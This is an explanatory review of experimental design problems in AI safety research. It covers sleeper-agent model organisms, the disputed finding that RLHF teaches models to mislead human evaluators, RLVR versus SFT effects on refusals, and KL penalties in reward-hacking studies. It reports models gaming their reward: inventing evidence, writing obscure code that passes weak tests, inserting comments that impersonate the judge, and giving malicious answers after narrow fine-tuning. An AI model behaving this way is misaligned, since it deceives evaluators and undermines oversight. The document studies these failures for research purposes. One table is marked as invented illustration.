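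The same caution applies to research that looks inside these models. Hubinger's colleagues found that a simple measurement of a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict when it was about to misbehave. But Hubinger told AXRP that such findings depend on exactly how the model stores the behaviour, so the team's artificial way of inserting it casts some doubt on them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) have since concluded, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly on how researchers trained the models.

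## The claim that human-feedback training teaches models to mislead people

Bad behaviour that appears after ordinary training would be stronger evidence of danger than a model organism, which researchers build to misbehave. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. After this training, their models were better at persuading people that wrong answers were right, but hardly any better at the tasks themselves. The machine learning conference ICLR published the study in 2025.

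Wen and colleagues stress that the effect was unintended, unlike the deliberately induced misbehaviour in *Sleeper Agents* and similar studies. A method that detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly did no better than chance on their own model, so they argue that deliberately induced misbehaviour is a poor test of methods meant to catch unintended misbehaviour.

The models in this study had the same settings before and after training, so the dispute isn't about a mismatch between arms. But those settings may have left persuasion as the only thing training could improve.

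### The original experiment

In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher with the reward model. A model that raises its score without getting better at the real task is reward hacking. Wen and colleagues suspected that people and reward models share some weaknesses, such as giving confident arguments higher ratings, so a model that learned to exploit the reward model might fool people too.

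The experiments used two tasks. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The starting models were versions of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B that had already learned the task formats through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

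For QuALITY, the team ran the training with two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The team meant this to imitate human checking, since people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward matched people's verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as those verdicts matched each other (0.63).

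People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had written them. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers had access to the passage and three minutes per question. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
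| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed the model's correctness. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, judged the trained model's work less accurately, so the rise in their errors was not due to a few gullible people. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard.

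According to the evaluators' comments, both versions of the model invented evidence on QuALITY, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. On APPS, the trained model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

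### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to extend Wen and colleagues' study to feedback from AI models. They ran the original code on QuALITY with the general reward model and got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, either "A" or "B" depending on the run. The published starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

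The cause seemed to be in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2's context window holds 4,096 tokens, so the stories needed some cutting, but far less than this. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for about 86 to 88% of questions.

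This left very little room for improvement. The model started at about 52%, and a perfect reader who answered the remaining 12 to 14% of questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score only 56 or 57%.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot. The task-specific reward model had the same limitation and was also trained without the stories.

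### How a shared setting can create an effect

A simplified formula shows why these faults matter so much. Suppose the average reward depends on how often the model is correct, C, and how persuasive its arguments are, P:

J(θ) = a C(θ) + b P(θ)

Here a and b are the weights that the reward model in effect gives to correctness (C) and persuasiveness (P). Training follows the gradient of J, and this gradient equals a times the gradient of C plus b times the gradient of P. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a is close to zero. If the language model can't find the right answer in the text it has, no small change to its parameters will make it much more accurate, so the gradient of C is close to zero. This experiment had both faults, and either is enough to remove most of the pressure towards correctness, leaving mainly the pressure to persuade.

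Checking the arms for mismatched settings would not have caught this, because the same 482-token limit applied to all of them. The problem is an interaction, as with the hypothetical safeguard that worked only at a high learning rate. The effect of RLHF may depend on whether the model and the reward model can read the story. In the terms of Google's tuning guide, the length limit was a fixed hyperparameter, so the conclusion needed a caveat about it.

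One useful control is to keep the training recipe but base the reward on the true answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) first trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that another language model, the judge, accepted. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. When the reward was based on the true answer instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason its accuracy had stayed flat. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the recipe itself may have been inadequate for that model, whatever the reward.

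Wen and colleagues had also run this control, rewarding correct answers directly. Correctness increased, which they took as a sign that their code worked. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have learned something from them, or perhaps from which of the two options looked more plausible. The reward model's inability to recognise correct answers would then be the more serious of the two faults. But the control doesn't make the original reward any more realistic, because it replaced that reward model.

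### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model with the whole story available to both the model and the general reward model. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B, because most of the stories are too long for Llama 2, and rewrote the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. To check how much the missing text mattered, they also ran the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on the text.

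| Run | Base model | Prompts | Story supplied | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama-2-7B | Original | 482 tokens to the model, none to the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| Full stories | Llama-3.1-8B | New | All of it to both | 72% | No |
| Restrictions restored | Llama-3.1-8B | New | 482 tokens to the model, none to the reward model | Little better than guessing | No |

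The last two runs give the cleanest comparison. With the same model and prompts, supplying the stories added roughly 20 points of accuracy. This is good evidence that leaving out the stories can keep RLHF from making a model more accurate. It doesn't show whether the model or the reward model needed the stories more, because Chandna and colleagues changed both models' access to them at the same time.

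Part of the rise from 49% to 72% may also come from learning the answer format. A score of 49% is no better than guessing, and elsewhere Chandna and colleagues report the same rise as going from 36% to 70%. A score well below 50% on a choice between two answers suggests that some responses contained no usable answer, and Chandna and colleagues did see incomplete responses early in training. Still, a model can't reach 70% by learning the format alone.

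The evidence on reward hacking is much weaker. The original run and the run with restrictions restored both withheld most of the text, but only the original showed reward hacking, so truncation alone can't explain it. Chandna and colleagues write that the hacking was "entirely due to" the two faults in the text supplied, but their third run contradicts this. They also changed several other things, at least one of which must have mattered.

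*Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al., 2026) retested several surprising claims about reinforcement learning and found that many hold only when the base model is already well suited to the task. Switching to a newer model can therefore change an experiment's result, even when the old model can't do the task.

The prompts also differed. The original prompt had the model answer first and then argue for its answer, so the argument could only defend the answer, not change it. The new prompt had the model reason first. The model was also told that a program would check its quotations against the story, and the reward model was told to distrust any that failed. This would discourage invented quotations, one of the main tricks in the original study, and could do so even when the reward model had no story to read.

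The rerun also has an ordinary hyperparameter mismatch. Chandna and colleagues manually retuned the learning rate, its schedule and the KL penalty for the new model, and a stronger KL penalty can reduce reward hacking on its own. Retuning was reasonable, since the old settings might have suited Llama 3.1 badly, but it means the new runs also differ from the original in tuning effort.

Besides the retuning, three things changed: the model, the prompts and the text. Testing every combination would take eight runs. Two are impractical because Llama 2 would have to read whole stories, and Chandna and colleagues did three of the other six. The most useful missing run would combine Llama 3.1 with the original prompts and the shortened stories. If reward hacking returned in that run, the new prompts probably made it disappear; otherwise, the new model or its settings probably did. Chandna and colleagues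 explain that they had a tight academic budget and that each run with long texts occupied eight A100 processors for about three days.

The result also depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires reward to rise and accuracy to fall. A run with rising reward and flat accuracy would not count, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues originally claimed. Accuracy in the original run fell by only about 2 points, so a small difference in accuracy could change a "yes" in the table to a "no".

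### What the rerun did not test

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue, as Wen and colleagues did, that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to mislead people. So the model with full stories would probably mislead people less, but nobody has measured this.

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model's wrong answers became more convincing, and the most striking result in the original study was about wrong answers only. Suppose they did become more convincing, by as much as in the original study with the general reward model. Before training, people would accept a wrong answer in about 24% of all cases (51% wrong, of which they accept 46.7%). After training, with the model right 72% of the time, the figure would be about 20% (28% wrong, of which they accept 70.2%). People would be misled slightly less often overall, even though mistakes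 had become much harder to spot.

The rerun also left out the task-specific reward model. That model never received the stories either, so the same criticism applies to it, but the effect of correcting the problem is unknown.

The criticism does the least damage to the original study's APPS experiment. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. The length limit might have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why people found them hard to read. But most problem descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program on real tests, so a model could get more reward by writing programs that worked. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, and until someone does, the APPS result is open to suspicion but not refuted.

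### Whether the flaws were part of the design

The original team replied that limited information was part of the design. The reward model was meant to be flawed, because it stood in for people who don't have time to check a long article. The team had not trained or prompted the model to deceive anyone, and argued that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They also said that cutting text is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents.

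The point about human judges has some merit. Most people can't read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so even the study's own evaluators can't have checked everything. Unlike the reward model, though, they could look up quotations. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had also lacked access to the full story, but those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

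The argument doesn't justify shortening the story for the model being trained. It is realistic to assume that human judges are busy, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally let it read the whole document. A company with little computing power might cut long texts, as the team said, but few would knowingly train a model on questions that usually can't be answered from the remaining text.

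Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. This is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have learned the true set-up from the table.

People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the claim that a standard training pipeline produced this effect is in doubt. For QuALITY, the training is better described as a model organism of RLHF with a judge that can't check facts. This also weakens the argument about detection methods, because "unintended" no longer distinguishes the two kinds of model as clearly. However, the failed detection test was on programs, where the set-up was less distorted.

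### Newer evidence for the general claim

Chandna and colleagues don't question the general idea that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Two 2026 studies show something similar with AI judges, in experiments where the models could read the whole problem.

In Wang's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers before training and 91% after it, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the wrong answers were fluent. One answer from a larger model was correct until the last step, which incorrectly added 5 + 8 + 28 to get 31, and an even stronger judge accepted it.

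Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern in a much more capable model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. As the model trained on harder mathematics problems against a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. Such comments are unlikely to fool a person, so neither study can replace the human evaluations.

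Kenton and colleagues' main finding is about a remedy, debate, in which the model also plays a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. With debate, accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and stayed near its peak. But the arms were again mismatched, because the debate arm used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower training could delay reward hacking even without a critic. A run without the critic at the lower rate, continued for several times as many steps, would show how much of the benefit comes from debate.

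## The claim that reinforcement learning preserves safety better than supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) preserves a model's refusals, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weakens them. In RLVR, which developers use mainly for mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model therefore can't raise its reward by being persuasive, as it can when it is trained on people's approval.

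*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon Web Services, claims that reinforcement learning preserves safety better than supervised fine-tuning. If the claim is true, developers can choose a training method that makes a model better at mathematics without making it less safe. Developers who rely on the claim may skip safety tests they need if it is wrong.

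### The Amazon comparison

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned models with the Qwen2.5 models from which they were trained. Six had gone through RLVR, and the team trained three of these and downloaded the other three. The SFT arm was two downloaded models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other teams had trained to reason at length about mathematics.

The safety test had 1,418 prompts from five collections, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after SFT.

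The average for RLVR hides a split between the models. Weighting each collection by its number of prompts reproduces both published averages, and it also gives a result for each model:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, SimpleRL-Zoo | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, CodeR1 | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, Amazon | 14.5% | 16.9% |
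| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, Amazon | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, SimpleRL-Zoo | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, Amazon | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Harmful answers became more common in four of the six RLVR models. The average fell only because of the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most of the prompts harmfully, so training could remove few refusals. The 32B model's increase of 4 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

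RLVR still did much less damage than SFT to the 32B model, the only starting model used in both arms. But it also improved the model's math scores very little. On MATH500, the score rose from 81.6% to 82.2% after RLVR, while the SFT models scored 93.2% and 91.6%. On the harder AIME24 problems, Cho and colleagues report a rise from 13.3% to 16.7%, compared with 60.0% and 53.3% for the SFT models. Undertraining could therefore explain why the RLVR model kept most of its refusals.

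One of the downloaded RLVR models did learn a lot. SimpleRL-Zoo raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its share of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. This is better evidence for the claim, but Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model that had not been trained as a chat assistant, and nobody trained it with SFT for comparison.

The training data differed too. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from long written reasoning, which may itself harm safety. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions, with and without the reasoning behind them. Safety fell much more when the reasoning was included. The models learned to justify answering harmful requests, for example by reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Including the reasoning also improved their mathematics far more.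 A 14B model's MATH500 score rose from 77.8% to 95.1% after training with the reasoning, and to 82.4% after training without it. So it is hard to say whether the loss of safety came from the style of the data or from how much the model changed.

### What the theory covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They treat an answer as following one of several "paths", r, each with a fixed chance g(r) of being correct and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety then changes by no more than

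|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's paths. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

If they aren't independent, a second bound limits the change to √χ², where χ² is another measure of how far the new policy is from the original. This bound is very loose at the settings used. With β = 0.001, as for the 32B model, the best policy multiplies the probability of a path that always succeeds by e¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to one that always fails, so it almost never fails when success is possible. If the original model took successful paths half the time, χ² is 1, and the bound allows safety to fall from 100% to zero.

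The argument also does little to distinguish RLVR from SFT. Both the reward and the KL penalty are averages over the training prompts, which are mathematics problems. If a model could change its answers to each prompt separately, neither RLVR nor SFT on mathematics would change its answers to harmful requests. The danger arises because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, and the theory leaves that out.

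Reinforcement learning also does not protect a model from a bad reward. According to *Bait* (2026), several studies have found that when an attacker writes a reward that favours harmful behaviour, reinforcement learning does more damage than SFT on harmful examples.

### Why the arms are hard to match

Using the same learning rate for SFT and reinforcement learning would not make the comparison fair, because the two methods compute their gradients differently. SFT follows the average of

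∇ log π(y*|x)

over example answers y*, which usually come from a person or another model. Reinforcement learning follows the average of

A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

over answers y that the model has just written itself. The advantage A measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, the most common algorithm for RLVR, compares answers in groups. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

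This might explain why Amazon's 32B model learned so little. The main text of the paper gives the training set as GSM8K, on which the model already scored 95.5%, so most groups would have contained only correct answers. (The appendix names a different dataset, MATH, which would have left more to learn.)

The main studies handled their settings in very different ways:

| Study | SFT arm | SFT learning rate | RL learning rate | KL coefficient | Training length |
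|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Downloaded, not tuned by the team | Not reported | Not reported | 0.0001 (7B), 0.001 (32B) | Not reported |
| *RL's Razor* | Tuned | 0.00001 to 0.00009 | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0 | SFT 1 or 2 epochs, RL 1 |
| *Retaining by Doing* | Trained, mostly at one setting | 0.000005 or 0.0001, by model size | Listed as the same | 0.05 | Usually 2 epochs |
| Joshi and colleagues, Llama runs | Retuned | 0.000005 to 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0 or 0.05 | 2 epochs |

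Only the reinforcement learning arm has a KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason that arm forgets less. *Retaining by Doing* reports that removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. *RL's Razor* found less forgetting with reinforcement learning even though none of its language model runs had a penalty.

### KL distance as a predictor of forgetting

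Most of the evidence concerns forgetting in general, and safety is either one of several abilities tested or not tested at all. *RL's Razor* is the strongest evidence for reinforcement learning because it tuned both arms. Dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. The paper plots each version's score on the new task against its average on six tests of older abilities, none of which measured refusals, and compares the best tradeoffs each method could achieve. Reinforcement learning kept the older abilities nearly unchanged as the new score rose, while SFT lost more of them.

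The proposed explanation is KL distance, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the original model's answers. Its link with forgetting had an R² of 0.96 in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, with forgetting measured on pictures of clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71. In the image network, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58.

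Two further experiments suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In the image task, the experimenters worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second experiment, SFT on data generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same tradeoff as reinforcement learning itself.

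In *Retaining by Doing*, where the link was weaker, a larger KL distance sometimes went with less forgetting. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a distance of 3.0 when it learned from its own correct answers, but 11.9 points at a distance of 9.2 when it learned from a larger model's answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that KL distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. The results in *GFT* (2026) match the original pattern, with SFT moving furthest and forgetting most, but a ranking of a few methods is weak support for a general law.

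There is very little evidence on safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that a higher SFT learning rate on Alpaca slightly lowered a model's safety score and slightly raised its KL distance. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't test whether SFT and reinforcement learning damage refusals equally at the same KL distance.

### What happens at lower SFT learning rates

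*Retaining by Doing* found a larger gap than *RL's Razor* and included two safety tests among its measures of retention. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without any loss on the other tasks. Lowering the learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers reduced forgetting, but the model couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more epochs.

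Joshi and colleagues reran part of this comparison with lower rates and smaller batches. The results, in percentage points and averaged over three seeds, were:

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings: gain / change elsewhere | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
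| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Nearly all the forgetting disappeared. For the 8B model on MMLU, SFT did as well as GRPO on both measures. The smaller batches probably helped, since they gave the model eight times as many training steps.

The original settings are somewhat uncertain. The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8B model, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the released training script. Their SFT rerun at the higher rate lost 33 points, close to the published 38.5, so the original SFT arm probably used that rate. They ran GRPO at 0.000005. If the original GRPO arm did too, the learning rates of the two arms differed tenfold. The comparison would still be fair if each rate suited its method, but the SFT rate clearly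 didn't.

Some of the gap remained in the 1B model, where GRPO still forgot less than SFT. Joshi and colleagues also tuned SFT's hyperparameters but ran GRPO at a single setting for each task. Tuning GRPO as well might have put it ahead again.

This rerun also does not refute *RL's Razor*, whose search already included the combination that worked best for SFT on MMLU, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The rerun used a smaller model and different training answers, and either difference might explain the disagreement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, so the match between teacher and student also matters.

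### The safety scores on their own

An average over many abilities can hide a loss of safety. Joshi and colleagues report separate scores, but they compare SFT with self-distillation rather than with reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. There is no reward, but the model still trains on its own answers, which *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both credit with preventing forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tuned both arms over the same learning rates and chose settings by the sum of new-task gain and retention.

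These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on two safety tests, where higher is better:

| Version | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Chemistry, SFT | 18.0% | 75.1% |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 13.4% | 73.0% |
| Tool use, SFT | 17.6% | 73.8% |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 15.8% | 74.3% |
| Bar exam questions, SFT | 10.7% | 65.2% |
| Bar exam questions, self-distillation | 11.8% | 70.9% |

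Every trained version was less safe than the original, even at settings chosen partly to preserve old abilities. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers, didn't consistently protect the model. It did better than SFT on the bar exam questions but worse on chemistry, and the same was true of a 14B model. On chemistry, SFT's average loss over all nine abilities was only 1.4 points, but its WildJailbreak score fell by 3.6.

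### Two explanations and a test to separate them

Reinforcement learning may itself be protective. Training a model on its own answers mostly shifts probability among answers it might already have produced, while SFT can pull it towards answers it would never have produced. *RL's Razor* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a model's own answers converges to the successful policy closest to the original.

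Other theoretical support is weaker because the comparisons are uneven. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT on new data alone can erase an old behaviour while reinforcement learning keeps it, but the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour. SFT also keeps the behaviour once its training data includes old examples. A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* has mismatched learning rates. It ran the stand-in for SFT at 0.15, which caused forgetting, and at 0.01, which was too low to learn the task, but at no rate in between. It ran the stand-in for reinforcement learning only at 0.01.

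Alternatively, reinforcement learning may preserve safety better only because it changes the model less at the settings people use. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found much larger weight changes after SFT than after reinforcement learning, and suggests that the pattern of forgetting might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates. The Amazon results fit this explanation well, since the 32B model in the RLVR arm barely improved at mathematics.

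For general abilities, the advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when SFT is well tuned. The claim about safety is suspect but not disproven, because none of these studies swept the learning rate for both SFT and reinforcement learning and reported refusals separately.

An experiment that could settle the matter would start with a chat model that has strong refusals and a task it often fails, so that both methods have room to improve its performance. Three arms would train on the same problems, one by SFT on another model's solutions, one by SFT on the chat model's own correct solutions, and one by RLVR without a KL penalty. Each arm would get the same compute for tuning and would run several seeds at each learning rate, with rates ranging from too low to learn the task to high enough to damage the model.

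The researchers would save versions of each model throughout training and compare refusals between versions with equal scores on the task. They would also test harmless requests, in case a model seemed safe only because it refused everything. If well-tuned SFT on another model's solutions kept as many refusals as RLVR, the original gap came from the settings. If RLVR kept more at every task score, it would have a real advantage, and the SFT arm trained on the model's own solutions would show whether SFT could match it with less compute. Measuring KL distance on a shared set of prompts would help show whether any remaining advantage comes from changing the model less.

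## KL penalties in studies of reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reinforcement learning may seem to preserve refusals only because it changes a model less. A KL penalty directly limits how much training changes a model, so a stronger penalty in one arm can make any other intervention in that arm look like a safeguard. This is a particular problem in research on reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

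A programming model that makes the tests report success instead of writing a working program is reward hacking. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

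Reward hacking and emergent misalignment both require a model to learn something from its training, so a model may look safe just because a strong KL penalty kept it from learning.

### True reward and KL distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can pursue an imperfect reward before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained other, mostly much smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then trained language models against these imperfect proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

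The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

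When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL distance the model had reached. A run with a penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but stopped earlier along it, and they describe the effect as "akin to early stopping". However, the penalty raised the proxy reward at any given distance, so someone who measured only the proxy would have seen a benefit that was absent from the gold reward.

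The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for one size of language model and one size of proxy, mostly with default settings, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

### Two arms on one curve

Suppose a team adds a warning to the prompt that tells the model not to exploit the reward, and suppose the warning has no effect. The treated arm happens to use a KL penalty and the baseline doesn't. Both follow the formula above with a = 1 and b = 0.4, so the true reward peaks at a KL distance of about 20. The results, all invented, are:

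| Arm | Steps | KL distance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no penalty | 500 | 16 | 1.78 |
| Baseline, no penalty | 1,000 | 64 | 1.35 |
| Useless warning, with penalty | 1,000 | 16 | 1.78 |

At 1,000 steps, the treated arm's true reward is 0.43 higher than the baseline's, and the team attributes the difference to the warning. But the baseline had reached the same true reward at step 500, when its KL distance was 16, the same as the treated arm's at step 1,000, so the arms don't differ at equal KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so half the steps give about a quarter of the distance.

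If the warning did work, say by lowering b to 0.3, the treated arm's true reward would be 2.34 at the same distance of 16. Its lead over the baseline at 1,000 steps would then be 0.99, with a little over half due to the warning and the rest to the penalty.

To make this comparison with real models, a team has to save checkpoints of each arm throughout training and plot true reward, or the rate of misbehaviour, against KL distance. If the two arms' curves coincide, the treatment has only done what stopping earlier would have done. A penalty can still be useful in that case, because developers usually can't see the true reward, so they don't know when to stop.

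### Limits of comparing at equal KL distance

True reward also rises and then falls outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, and a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 study as its closest predecessor.

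But KL distance is a poor measure for comparing different training methods. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance to produce the same gains, and also the same damage. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning calls for the same caution. Some changes to a model increase KL distance without affecting the reward, and a targeted change that adds little KL distance can alter its behaviour a great deal.

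A small distance doesn't rule out reward hacking either. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers get enormously inflated scores. Some models can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, despite the penalty. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best model become more and more useful.

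The coefficient β is a worse guide to how far a model has moved than the KL distance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that incorrect ways of estimating the penalty's gradient are common in widely used software libraries, so two arms with the same β may not have the same penalty. β can also change during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first study of RLHF on language models used a feedback controller to adjust it. The lecture also shows a run with β = 0 in which the KL distance rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how far a model has moved either.

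### A KL penalty as a defence against emergent misalignment

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could add a KL penalty to every run. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this with SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They minimised

L + λ KL

where L is the ordinary loss on the example answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training data was either insecure code or subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security.

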